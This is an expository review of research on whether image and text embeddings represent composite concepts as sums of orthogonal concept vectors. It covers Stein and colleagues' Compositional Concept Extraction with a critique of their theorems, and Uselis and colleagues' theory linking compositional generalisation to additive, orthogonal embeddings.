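The definition also depends on subtracting the mean first. Otherwise, the averages for "red" and "sphere" both contain the shared vector u₀, so their sum contains it twice, while the red sphere contains it once. Weights of one half would correct this but would also halve the contributions of colour and shape. An exactly additive grid therefore generally fails the definition without this step, which Stein and colleagues include.

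### Scoring concepts and images

Stein and colleagues measure how strongly an image expresses a concept by its concept score, the cosine similarity between the image's embedding z and the concept's vector:

s(z, c) = cos(z, R(c)).

Their first lemma is that the score for a composite is a weighted sum of the scores for its parts. The lemma uses the same weights as the definition, but its proof rescales them: the weight for a becomes w_a times the length of R(a), divided by the length of R(a and b). For example, if "red" and "sphere" are orthogonal vectors of length 1 and both weights are 1, their sum has length √2. An image that scores 0.6 for red and 0.5 for sphere scores (0.6 + 0.5)/√2, or about 0.78, for the sum. This follows from geometry alone for any two vectors, so it doesn't establish whether images of red spheres lie near the sum.

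The compositionality score addresses that question. For each image, it takes the vectors of the concepts that the image shows and finds the non-negative weights λ that bring their sum as close as possible to the embedding. The score is the average remaining distance:

score = average over images of the smallest ‖z − Σ λ_c R(c)‖ with every λ_c ≥ 0.

Suppose the vector for red is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for sphere is (0, 1, 0). For a red sphere with the embedding (0.8, 0.5, 0.6), the best weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the error is 0.6. If the embedding were (0.8, −0.2, 0.6), the best weight for sphere would be 0, and the error would rise to 0.63.

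Stein and colleagues credit this score to Andreas, but it differs from his tree reconstruction error (TRE). TRE fits the concept vectors and uses them in the same way for every input, whereas this score takes the concept vectors as given and fits separate weights for each image. It therefore measures how far each image's representation lies from the wedge between its concept vectors. It does not measure whether "red" has a similar weight in all red things.

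### Finding concepts without labels

If images are labelled, one can average the embeddings of red things, but without labels a method has to find groups of similar images, which may not correspond to concepts. Stein and colleagues compared several existing methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions along which the embeddings vary most. K-means sorts the embeddings into clusters and uses the cluster centres as concept vectors. Dictionary learning finds a set of vectors such that each embedding can be rebuilt from only a few of them, and semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) rebuilds embeddings with weights that can't be negative.

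Stein and colleagues argue that PCA constrains the angles too much and the others too little. PCA makes all its vectors orthogonal, but three centred colour vectors that sum to zero can't all be at right angles. The other methods put no restriction on the angle between a colour and a shape. Their own method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), makes attributes orthogonal to one another and leaves the angles within an attribute free:

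1. Choose the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each, and the dimension of the subspace (a flat slice of the embedding space) that each attribute will occupy.
2. Start with a random subspace.
3. Project the embeddings onto the subspace and cluster them by direction. The cluster centres are the provisional concepts.
4. Hold the clusters fixed and adjust the subspace by a step of gradient ascent, so that embeddings lie closer to their own cluster and further from the others.
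5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the result settles, then keep the cluster centres as the concepts of one attribute.
6. Remove the subspace from every embedding, so that nothing in those directions remains, and return to step 2 for the next attribute.

On the grid of colours and shapes, the first pass might find a subspace in which the images form a red, a green and a blue cluster. After step 6, the embeddings no longer differ in those directions, so the next pass can find the shapes.

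Step 4 also includes a term that keeps clusters in the subspace consistent with the full space. It rewards a high cosine similarity between each cluster centre, mapped back to the full space, and the average of the original embeddings in that cluster. Without this term, the method can find a subspace with neat clusters that correspond poorly to the full space. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures, dropping the term reduced the average cosine similarity between the discovered concepts and the labelled ones from 0.99 to 0.78.

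Step 6 forces the attributes to be orthogonal, so the angles between CCE's concepts are not evidence about the encoder. The results also depend on the researcher's choices in step 1. For CLEVR, Stein and colleagues asked for three concepts per attribute, the correct number for both colour and shape.

### How well the sums fit

Their 1,001 CLEVR images each show one object in one of three colours and one of three shapes, which gives a grid of nine combinations. They also used 261 CUB photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, and 1,125 statements from a text dataset called Truth, each either true or false and about one of three topics. They embedded the images with CLIP and the statements with the language model Llama 2.

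The table gives the compositionality scores (lower is better) and the results of a prediction test (higher is better). For this test, Stein and colleagues trained a linear model to detect each composite from an image's scores for the base concepts. They measured the model's average precision, which is 1 if it ranks every image of the composite above all other images.

| Concept vectors | CLEVR, score | CUB, score | Truth, score | CLEVR, prediction | CUB, prediction | Truth, prediction |
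|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| K-means | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| PCA | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Semi-NMF | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
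| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

Setting all the weights to zero leaves the embedding itself, so the score can't exceed the average length of the embeddings. Random vectors hardly improve on this, because in high-dimensional space they are almost orthogonal to every image embedding. The last row is therefore roughly the average length, and we can express the other scores as fractions of it.

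Even the labelled concepts leave a large error by this standard. The remaining distance is 64% of the average length on CLEVR, 85% on CUB and 86% on Truth. If the embeddings in each dataset have similar lengths, these figures correspond to 41%, 72% and 74% of the squared length. On CLEVR, CCE found nearly the same vectors as the labelled concepts (their average cosine similarity is 0.992), and those vectors explain somewhat more than half of the variation.

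Much of the error probably comes from differences between images of the same composite concept. The score applies to single images, and two photographs of small white birds differ in species, pose and background. Computing the score on the nine composite averages would show how much error comes from composition itself, but the published scores don't separate the two sources.

A better score also doesn't reliably mean that a method found the right concepts. CCE, dictionary learning and k-means all scored better on Truth than the labelled averages, though their vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.80, 0.69 and 0.65 to the labelled ones. An unsupervised method can lower the score by choosing vectors that also capture some of the unlabelled variation.

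CCE's lead in the score may not be robust either. In a separate comparison of CCE variants, Stein and colleagues report that the full method scored 3.41 on CLEVR (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.48 on CUB. Those scores would put dictionary learning ahead on CLEVR and PCA ahead on CUB. Stein and colleagues don't explain why they differ from the main results. With two other image encoders, CCE again came first among the unsupervised methods on CLEVR, scoring 3.87 with a vision transformer (3.69 for labelled concepts) and 1.78 with ResNet-50 (1.77 for labelled concepts).

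### The prediction test

In the prediction test, CCE leads only on CLEVR. On CUB, it scores 0.648, slightly below PCA (0.663), k-means and dictionary learning. All the methods score far below the labelled averages (0.808).

This test provides little evidence about addition in any case. A linear model can detect images of red spheres by adding each image's scores for red and sphere and checking whether the sum exceeds a threshold, provided the base scores separate the images cleanly. The model doesn't use the average embedding of the red spheres, so a high result doesn't show where that average lies.

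The test does help explain why some methods fail. For each concept, Stein and colleagues also used the best vector each method found to calculate the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it. On CLEVR, k-means reached at least 0.999 for red cubes but no more than 0.765 for red. CCE reached 0.923 for red cubes and 1.000 for red. K-means had apparently found clusters for whole composites, which are easy to recognise but don't provide separate concepts to combine. CCE searches one subspace at a time, so it can find colours independently of shape.

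### Concepts found in larger datasets

Stein and colleagues then applied CCE to larger collections without using the concept labels. They named each discovered concept by looking at its highest-scoring images, then added pairs of concept vectors and checked which images scored highest for the sum. In the bird photographs, CCE found a concept for birds in people's hands, which the dataset doesn't label. Adding its vector to the one for white birds retrieved images of white birds in people's hands.

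People can be generous when they name such groups, so an automatic check is useful. Stein and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to name each concept from its top 20 images. In a set of ImageNet photographs, it named two concepts "Dogs" and "Sleeping in various environments", and their sum "Sleeping Dogs". But it named two bird concepts "Wrens" and "Birds with food in their beaks", and their sum just "Wrens". These are selected examples, reported without a count of successes and failures.

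The concepts were also useful for classification. Stein and colleagues converted each input to its list of concept scores and trained a linear classifier on the lists. The tasks were to identify bird species (CUB), diagnose skin lesions (HAM10000), judge whether statements were true (Truth) and sort newsgroup posts by topic (News). With the largest number of concepts they tried, the accuracies were as follows:

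| Method | CUB | HAM10000 | Truth | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 76.5% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 61.7% |
| Semi-NMF | 75.8% | 76.3% | 87.4% | 62.2% |
| Dictionary learning | 75.3% | 79.7% | 87.5% | 61.0% |
| K-means | 75.0% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 57.0% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 77.4% | 87.1% | 62.0% |

CCE came first on three of the four tasks, but by less than a percentage point each time, and semi-NMF and PCA beat it on News. It also took more than two hours on News, while PCA took about three seconds.

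On CUB and HAM10000, CCE's scores gave much better accuracy than the original embeddings. Each score is the dot product of the concept vector and the embedding, both scaled to length 1, so a linear classifier on the scores is also a linear classifier on the scaled embeddings. The scores therefore add no information, and the gain must come from the scaling or from easier training. None of these results requires the concept vectors to add up to composites.

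### Right angles from averaging

Stein and colleagues compared labelled averages for concepts in CLEVR and found cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.19 for the nine pairs of a colour and a shape. Within attributes, five of the six cosines were much further from zero, at −0.49, −0.49 and −0.52 for the three pairs of colours, −0.68 for sphere and cube, and −0.64 for sphere and cylinder. The exception was cube and cylinder, at −0.13. They concluded that concepts are orthogonal and can be combined if they come from different attributes, but not if they come from the same one.

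The pattern within attributes follows from centring, which makes the colour vectors sum to zero for any encoder. Non-zero vectors that sum to zero can't all be orthogonal. If three such vectors have equal length, each pair must be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. The colour vectors match this almost exactly. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the same 120-degree baseline for a different use of embeddings.

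The cosines for shapes are more informative because they depart from −0.5. When three vectors sum to zero, the angles between them determine their relative lengths, so the vector for sphere must be about 1.3 times as long as the other two. CLIP therefore places cubes and cylinders closer to each other than to spheres, as one might expect from their appearance. This finding about the encoder concerns similarity between shapes, not composition.

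Averaging can also make the vectors for different attributes nearly orthogonal. In Theorem 3.1, Stein and colleagues assume that every composite has an independent random vector, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In this chance baseline, the vectors for "red sphere" and "red cube" have nothing in common. They prove that the averages for colours and shapes are still nearly orthogonal when the dimension d is high.

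On the 3-by-3 grid, the reason is a simple cancellation. Independent random vectors are almost orthogonal to one another, and each has a squared length of about d. The averages for "red" and "sphere" have one composite in common, the red sphere, which has a weight of ⅓ in each. Their dot product is therefore about d/9. Each of these averages also has a dot product of about d/9 with the overall mean, and so does the mean with itself. Subtracting the mean from both averages gives

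d/9 − d/9 − d/9 + d/9 = 0.

If each of the nine composites were given a random d-dimensional vector, the typical cosine between the resulting colour and shape vectors would be about 1/√d, or 0.04 for 512 dimensions. The nine cosines in CLIP are larger, with a root mean square of 0.11, so its colours and shapes are less orthogonal than this random baseline. But real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes large cosines more common, so this result isn't evidence against CLIP. A fair baseline would shuffle the real composite embeddings among the cells and recompute the angles.

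Because centring makes the colour vectors sum to zero, their dot products with any shape vector also sum to zero. The average dot product between colours and shapes is therefore exactly zero in any encoder, even if individual pairs are far from orthogonal. Only the absolute values of the dot products can show how close the pairs are to orthogonal.

### What the theorem does not establish

Stein and colleagues present Theorem 3.1 as proof that both properties are necessary for compositionality. On DebugML, their research blog, they write more cautiously that they proved it "in a simplified setting". But the theorem doesn't assume that composites are sums of any kind, so it can't show that composing concepts by summing them requires either property.

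Orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for additive structure. The additive reconstructions in the four-vector example are exact sums, even though their vectors for red and sphere are 117 degrees apart. Random composites on a large grid have nearly orthogonal attribute vectors but almost no additive structure.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about two papers that found orthogonal directions for related concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal". It repeats their analysis with nonsense categories, including one that contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and finds the same orthogonality. The orthogonality also appears when random vectors replace the trained ones, and between joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions. This is partly because whitening pushes vectors towards right angles, so the critique doesn't apply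 directly to Stein and colleagues' averages. But the same remedy applies to both, which is to test categories that shouldn't show the pattern.

An untrained encoder is one such control. Uselis and colleagues measured the similarity between concept vectors from different attributes and found averages of about 0.09 to 0.12 in trained vision encoders and 0.32 in an untrained one. Averaging evidently doesn't guarantee nearly orthogonal vectors in a real network, and training brings them closer to orthogonal. Some of this change could come from trained embeddings varying in more directions, which brings any two vectors closer to a right angle. Repeating the measurement with shuffled labels for each encoder would show how much.

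### Half a reconstruction

In Corollary B.4, Stein and colleagues try to show that random composites can be written as sums. They show that the vector for "red sphere" has a non-zero cosine with the averages for "red" and "sphere", and a cosine near zero with those for other colours and shapes. They conclude that the vector for "red sphere" is approximately a combination of those for "red" and "sphere", and so that compositionality holds with high probability.

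The red sphere is guaranteed to have a non-zero cosine with "red" because it is one of the three composites averaged to get "red", but this doesn't make the reconstruction accurate. On a 3-by-3 grid of random vectors, the centred red sphere has a cosine of about 0.5 with each of its two base concepts. Since the base concepts are orthogonal, together they account for 0.5² + 0.5², or half, of its squared length. On a 10-by-10 grid, the cosines are about 0.3 and the share is 18%. These shares are the R² values of the chance baseline. If they counted as approximate compositionality, every possible encoder would have it.

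### A proof about rankings

Theorem B.5 assumes that all concept vectors have length 1, that those of different attributes are orthogonal, and that each one ranks images perfectly, so that every red image scores higher for red than any image that isn't red. The vectors need not be random. Stein and colleagues conclude that the concepts are compositional, because the sum of "red" and "sphere" ranks every red sphere above every other image.

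Their proof compares an image x of a red sphere with an image x′ of something else. Up to a factor of √2, the difference between their scores for the sum is

[s(x, red) − s(x′, red)] + [s(x, sphere) − s(x′, sphere)].

The last step of the proof treats both brackets as positive. They are positive if x′ is neither red nor a sphere. If x′ is a red cube, however, the assumptions guarantee only that the second bracket is positive. The red cube may be a much more vivid red than the red sphere, which makes the first bracket negative and possibly larger. The following four images satisfy all the assumptions:

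| Image | Score for red | Score for sphere | Score for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red sphere | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| red cube | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| blue sphere | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| blue cube | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Both red images score higher for red than either blue one, and both spheres score higher for sphere than either cube. But the sum ranks the red cube and the blue sphere above the red sphere, so the theorem is false as stated. No other positive weights rank the red sphere first, because it outranks the red cube only if the weight for sphere is more than six times the weight for red, and it outranks the blue sphere only if the weight for red is more than six times the weight for sphere.

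The conclusion does hold under the stronger assumption that the gap in scores between images with and without one concept is larger than the range of scores for the other concept among images that have it. In other words, whether an object is red has to affect the scores more than how red it is. Clean pictures of single objects may meet this condition, but photographs often won't. Stein and colleagues' opening example is a failure of this general kind. PCA found vectors for white birds and for small birds in the CUB photographs, but the images closest to their sum weren't small white birds, even though PCA's vectors are always orthogonal.

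Even the repaired theorem would only be about rankings. It would show that the sum detects red spheres well, as a linear readout might, but not that their average embedding equals the sum.

### Limits and later work

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations, such as "hot dog", don't get their meaning from their parts in this way. Their definition also treats a composite as an unordered set of concepts, so it can't distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)". CCE doesn't name the concepts it finds, and naming hundreds of them by hand takes considerable effort. CCE also depends on balanced data. The more red images Stein and colleagues removed from CLEVR, the further the discovered vector for red moved from the labelled one.

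Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the weighted-sum definition but object that CCE needs many images of the same concept. Their method extracts an object and its attributes, such as colour and material, from a single image, so that an image generator can recombine them. They also assume, citing Stein and colleagues, that concepts can be combined when their vectors are roughly orthogonal. The success of a method built on this assumption would show that orthogonality is a useful constraint, but it wouldn't fill the gaps in the proofs.

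Better evidence that orthogonality matters comes from language models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the angle between two concept vectors predicts how well a model handles the concepts in combination. For each vector in a set, they add up the absolute cosines between it and the others. They define interference as the largest of these sums divided by the number of vectors, which for two concepts is half the absolute cosine. They calculate interference without showing the model any examples of the combination.

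In one experiment, they trained small networks on between 4% and 80% of the distinct SCAN commands. They obtained a vector for each word, such as "jump", by averaging the network's internal activity at that word over many commands. The networks made the most errors on commands whose words had the highest interference, and accuracy rose almost steadily as interference fell. In another experiment, they took the vector for a fact from an English prompt ("the capital of Spain is") and a set of directions for Spanish from Spanish texts. The angle between the fact's vector and the Spanish directions helped predict whether a large language model could recall the fact in Spanish.

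Averaging can't easily explain these results, because it would push all pairs of concepts towards right angles, whereas Lu and colleagues compare pairs within the same model. Their explanation is that a network reads its concepts imperfectly, so when two vectors overlap, the presence of one distorts the reading of the other. The same thing happens in a non-orthogonal basis, where the dot product with one basis vector includes a contribution from another. The evidence is correlational, however, and pairs of concepts with similar vectors may be harder to combine for other reasons. It also concerns only whether a model can use two concepts together, which it might do without representing the combination as their sum.

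## Composition as recognising unseen combinations

Compositionality can also be defined by what a classifier can do with an embedding, rather than by where the embedding lies. On this view, a representation is compositional if simple readouts trained on some combinations of concepts can recognise every base concept in all combinations. Uselis and colleagues (2026) define compositional generalisation similarly and prove that, under certain conditions, it is possible only if the embeddings are additive and the attributes are orthogonal. If real encoders met those conditions, the proof would explain why their embeddings are additive, but one of the conditions requires much more than recognising unseen combinations.

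### Readouts for every cell

The definition starts from the grid of composite concepts, with one embedding z per cell. Each value of each attribute has a linear readout that computes the score w · z + b, and the prediction for each attribute is its highest-scoring value. An encoder is linearly compositional if some choice of weights gets every attribute right in every cell. The readouts have to be linear because a flexible enough readout could memorise the answers for any set of distinct embeddings. Linear readouts include classifiers trained on a fixed encoder, the last layer of most neural networks, and the text prompts that CLIP uses as weights.

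In practice, the readouts are trained on only part of the grid, so the definition must also list the permitted training sets. Some earlier studies, for example, trained on a random 70% of the combinations, and others on any set that included every base concept. Given such a list, Uselis and colleagues set three requirements.

Divisibility means that for every combination of attribute values, the space contains some point that the readouts would assign to that combination. A one-dimensional embedding fails this test even for two colours and two shapes. The colour boundary and the shape boundary are two points on a line, so they divide it into three intervals, which is too few for the four combinations.

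Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on every combination. For example, readouts trained on red spheres, red cubes and blue cubes must also recognise both the colour and the shape of a blue sphere. Transferability implies divisibility.

Stability means that retraining on a different permitted set doesn't change the predicted probabilities for any image. If readouts trained without blue spheres give a picture a 90% chance of showing something red, readouts trained without red cubes must also give it a 90% chance.

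### Perfect classification without addition

The earlier example with four vectors shows that perfect readouts don't require additive embeddings. The red cube is at (2, 1), the red sphere at (2, 3), the blue cube at (0, 1) and the blue sphere at (0, 5). These vectors fail the equal-shift test, yet an object is red exactly when its first coordinate is above 1, and a sphere exactly when its second is above 2.

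A linear readout only requires each embedding to lie on the correct side of some boundaries, so the embedding can be anywhere in the region they define, whereas additivity fixes its exact position. Uselis and colleagues could therefore construct embeddings with perfect linear readouts and an R² as low as 0.32. Adding more values per attribute doesn't remove the problem, because the regions can be arbitrarily thin and irregular.

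Training may not find a perfect readout even when one exists. Suppose we leave out the blue cube and choose the colour boundary with the widest margin between the remaining red and blue points. The only blue point is then the sphere at (0, 5), so the boundary slants and the blue cube ends up on the red side.

The table shows what happens if we move the spheres and keep the cubes where they are. In each case, we assume that widest-margin readouts are trained on every possible set of three cells. Perfect readouts for the full grid exist in every row.

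| Red sphere | Blue sphere | Transferable | Stable | Additive | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (0, 5) | no | no | no | no |
| (2, 3) | (0, 3.5) | yes | no | no | no |
| (2.5, 3) | (0.5, 3) | yes | no | yes | no |
| (2, 3) | (0, 3) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, the readouts recognise the missing combination every time, even though the embeddings aren't additive. This fits Andreas's finding that a language with a high reconstruction error could still work for new combinations. Only the last row, in which the four embeddings form a rectangle, is stable.

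### From stability to equal shifts

Proposition 1 of the paper generalises the last row to k attributes with two values each. It applies to two kinds of permitted training set. The first is any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 cells, just over half the grid. The second consists of an anchor cell and, for each attribute, the cell that differs from the anchor only in that attribute, which makes k + 1 cells in total. With two attributes, both kinds contain three of the four cells. If the three requirements hold for all sets of one kind, and gradient descent trains the readouts with the usual cross-entropy loss, then the embeddings are additive and the shifts of different attributes are at right angles.

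The argument is easiest to follow with two colours and two shapes:

1. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent gradually turns it towards the one with the widest margin. This boundary crosses the shortest line between the classes at its midpoint and at a right angle. Each class here includes the points between its members, and the training points nearest the boundary are called support vectors.
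2. Suppose the training set consists of the red sphere, the red cube and the blue sphere. As the only blue example, the blue sphere must be a support vector for colour. Every composite is the only example of its colour in some permitted set, and stability keeps the boundary the same for all these sets. All four composites are therefore equally far from the colour boundary. By the same reasoning, they are all equally far from the shape boundary.
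3. The shortest line from the blue sphere to the red class ends at the red sphere, at the red cube or somewhere between them. Following it can only make the shape score less sphere-like or leave it unchanged.
4. Now train on the blue sphere, the blue cube and the red sphere. The shortest line from the blue class to the red sphere starts somewhere between the two blue objects, so following it can only make the shape score more sphere-like or leave it unchanged.
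5. The lines in steps 3 and 4 have the same length and both cross the colour boundary at a right angle, so they are the same vector. The shape score must therefore stay unchanged, which means that both lines run from the blue sphere to the red sphere.
6. The same argument for cubes gives the same vector again. Changing blue to red is thus an equal shift for both shapes, and the grid is additive.
7. The colour shift leaves the shape score unchanged, so it runs parallel to the shape boundary. The shape shift is at a right angle to that boundary, and hence to the colour shift.

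The published proof covers only the sets of k + 1 cells in detail. The argument also works for the larger sets, because some of them contain a composite as the only example of its value.

The proof also assumes that the readouts are scaled to give the support vectors scores of 1 and −1. Under gradient descent, the scores keep growing past that scale and the probabilities tend to 0 or 1, so in the limit equal probabilities imply only equal predictions. The steps above still hold because they require only that the boundary stay the same.

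Conversely, if the embeddings are additive and the shifts are orthogonal, the readouts are correct everywhere, whichever permitted set they were trained on. Two cells that differ only in colour are one colour shift apart. A red cell and a blue cell that also differ in another attribute are further apart, by Pythagoras's theorem, because the shifts are at right angles. One pair that differs only in colour is therefore enough to fix the colour boundary. The grid contains 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so any training set with more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ cells includes both members of at least one.

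### The premise that does the work

The conclusion depends on stability. The second row of the table satisfies the other two requirements without being additive, and the third satisfies them without being orthogonal. The claim in the paper's title, that compositional generalisation requires linear, orthogonal representations, is true if the definition includes stability, but a model can recognise every unseen combination without such representations. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work, so it isn't known how close to additive the embeddings must be when retraining changes the probabilities only slightly.

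Stability implies so much here partly because the permitted training sets include very lopsided ones. With ten two-valued attributes, the grid has 1,024 cells and the larger training sets have 513. A random set of that size contains about 256 examples of each value, whereas the proof uses sets with only one example of some value. Suppose we move one composite in an exactly additive, orthogonal grid further from the colour boundary. The grid is no longer additive, but nearly all training sets still give exactly the same readouts, because other pairs of cells determine the boundaries. Stability across typical training sets therefore doesn't guarantee exact additivity.

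The restriction to two values per attribute matters less. The equal-shift test compares only two values of an attribute at a time, so if the requirements hold for every choice of two values per attribute, the whole grid is additive. But this requires training separate readouts for each pair of values. Uselis and colleagues don't prove the result for a single set of readouts that chooses among many values, although they test for the same structure in datasets with up to 68 values per attribute.

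A larger gap between the theory and real models is that the theory keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the readouts. CLIP trains its image and text encoders together, once, on one dataset. Its text prompts are not refitted to different parts of a grid, and they are not guaranteed to produce widest-margin boundaries. The theory also gives each composite one embedding, while different pictures of red spheres have different embeddings. The theory can include non-linear readouts by treating their hidden layers as part of the encoder, but its conclusion then applies to the last hidden layer and not necessarily to the original embedding.

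### How many dimensions the embeddings need

The same framework implies that an embedding needs at least k dimensions if linear readouts classify k attributes correctly in every cell. If we consider only two values of each attribute, each attribute has one boundary. Three such attributes make eight composites, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. In general, k flat boundaries in fewer than k dimensions produce fewer than the 2ᵏ regions needed.

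This limit doesn't depend on the number of values per attribute, because one axis per attribute can hold them all. For example, if red, green and blue are at positions 1, 2 and 3, the readout for position j can compute 2jx − j². At x = 2, the scores are 3, 4 and 3, so green scores highest.

These scores reflect distance, so at x = 1 green scores 0 and blue scores −3, though both are wrong. A stricter design would give every correct value the same score and every incorrect value the same lower score. Uselis and colleagues prove that this requires at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k attributes of n values, except for one special choice of the two scores. With three colours and three shapes, each composite has six scores, but its colour scores always have the same total as its shape scores. That leaves five independent scores, which is also the largest number of dimensions an additive grid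 of this size can span.

An embedding with 768 coordinates, a realistic size, has room for 768 attributes under the first limit but only 85 attributes with ten values each under the second.

The stricter design also leads to additivity without any assumption about gradient descent or retraining. If the colour scores never depend on shape, and the shape scores never depend on colour, then replacing every embedding with its additive reconstruction leaves all the scores unchanged. The part of the embedding that the readouts can detect is therefore additive. Orthogonality doesn't follow. The assumption also contains most of the conclusion, since it excludes any influence of shape on the colour scores.

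Pretrained encoders seem to fall between the two designs. For attributes with a natural order, such as size or position, four or fewer dimensions usually account for 95% of the variance among the concept vectors. In one CLIP-type model, the six sizes in dSprites need one dimension and the ten vertical positions in MPI3D need four. Unordered attributes, such as animal species, need more dimensions.

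Uselis and colleagues also trained embeddings directly, without images or an encoder, to find the fewest dimensions that allowed 99% accuracy. With a loss like CLIP's, about k were usually enough. A loss like SigLIP's required about 2k, and restricting the embeddings to length 1 added roughly one more dimension. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings, although some grids were so small that the chance baseline was high. Except on the largest grids, training covered every combination, so this additive structure arose without any need to generalise.

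### Accuracy on unseen combinations

Real encoders are only partly additive, with an R² of about 0.4 to 0.6 in the survey described earlier. To test whether differences in R² matter, Uselis and colleagues compared nearly 30 encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on another 10%. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on PUG-Animal, dSprites and MPI3D, and an untrained network had the lowest R² and accuracy. The trend held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, but flattened where most encoders were almost perfectly accurate. It also appeared when text prompts replaced the trained readouts on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO.

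"Unseen" has a weak meaning in some of these tests. The six attributes of dSprites form 180,000 combinations, so a 10% training sample contains about 600 images for each pairing of a colour with a shape. The readouts are therefore trained on many red hearts, but none with exactly the same size, orientation and position as the test image. PUG-Animal is harder because each pairing of an animal with a background has only nine images. A random 10% sample contains no images of about 39% of these pairings.

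The theory's second prediction is that the concept vectors of different attributes should be orthogonal. Training brings them closer to orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.1, compared with about 0.53 to 0.55 for vectors of the same attribute. Centring accounts for part of this difference, because it makes the two vectors of a two-valued attribute exact opposites, with an absolute cosine of 1.

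The effect weakens as the number of values grows. In ImageNet-AO, with 80 nouns and 80 adjectives, one CLIP model averaged 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. The untrained network, which is the more useful comparison, averaged 0.49 there, both within and across attributes.

### What a correlation between models can show

Earlier studies found similar correlations. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, found that CLIP models with more disentangled image and text embeddings were more accurate on ImageNet-AO, a set of generated pictures of objects with unusual attributes. They created the set, which excludes known combinations, because they argued that tests of CLIP often used combinations that might have been in its training data. Uselis and colleagues point out that this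 study derived its attribute and object directions from isolated words or pictures, and that these directions may not match what the same concepts contribute in combination.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) compared vision transformers fine-tuned on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. It measured disentanglement by altering a model's representation of colour or shape and checking the effect on the output. More disentangled models did better on unseen pairs of shape and colour. They also did better on test images like those in the training set, which suggests that disentanglement may partly be a sign of a generally better model.

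The same explanation could apply to the correlation with R². An encoder that represents colour and shape clearly will tend to have accurate readouts and less unexplained variation in its embeddings. A stronger test would compare R² with the drop in accuracy between seen and unseen combinations, which would remove some of the effect of general quality.

The two measures are also linked, because Uselis and colleagues use the same readouts to measure accuracy and to define the projection behind R². If those readouts pick up noise, accuracy falls, and R² probably falls too because the projection lets in more noise. Measuring R² with a separate set of readouts would help separate the two measures.

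Training data may be another common cause. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tested CLIP on combinations of objects that were absent from its pretraining data and found that the frequency of the individual objects in that data accurately predicts its performance. Encoders trained on different collections may therefore differ in accuracy because the relevant concepts appear more often in some collections than in others.

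These correlations are still useful, because a lack of relationship would have counted against the theory. But they can't show that making an encoder more additive would improve its accuracy. Testing that would require changing one encoder's additivity while keeping its knowledge of the base concepts the same.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues (2025) came closer to such an experiment by training networks from scratch and controlling which combinations they saw. They used two labelled attributes at a time. In the simplest setting, each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in two of its three possible combinations during training. Accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations. It fell on unseen combinations by around 78% for handwritten digits, but by only 3% for the orientation of a simple shape. These results overstate the networks' accuracy,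 because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test set.

After a fourfold increase in training images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But in this experiment each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a sphere and every sphere is red, no number of images can show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape. More images can't make up for a lack of varied combinations in this extreme case, but the result is weaker evidence about datasets in which most concepts already occur in several combinations.

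Training on more combinations improved the networks' accuracy and changed their internal representations. When training covered less than about 10% of the possible combinations, even readouts fitted afterwards to all combinations could not recover the attributes reliably. From about 25% coverage, these readouts were almost perfect, but the networks' own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75% coverage, R² exceeded 0.8, the vectors of different attributes were nearly orthogonal, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most datasets.

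In the middle stage, linear readouts can recover the attributes even though the embeddings are not strongly additive. The last stage is harder to interpret because the researchers computed R² over the whole grid, and by then the network had been trained on at least three quarters of it. The wider coverage may have increased both additivity and accuracy, without one causing the other.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if embeddings are exactly additive, and the concept vectors are as independent as an additive grid allows, two combinations per value are enough to determine the rest when there are two attributes. In a 10-by-10 grid, 20 cells determine the other 80. They tried this on pretrained encoders by estimating the concept vectors from two combinations per value and using them to classify the rest. The best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset, but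 none was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. This is better evidence of useful additive structure than the correlation with R², because it tests the vectors on combinations that weren't used to estimate them.

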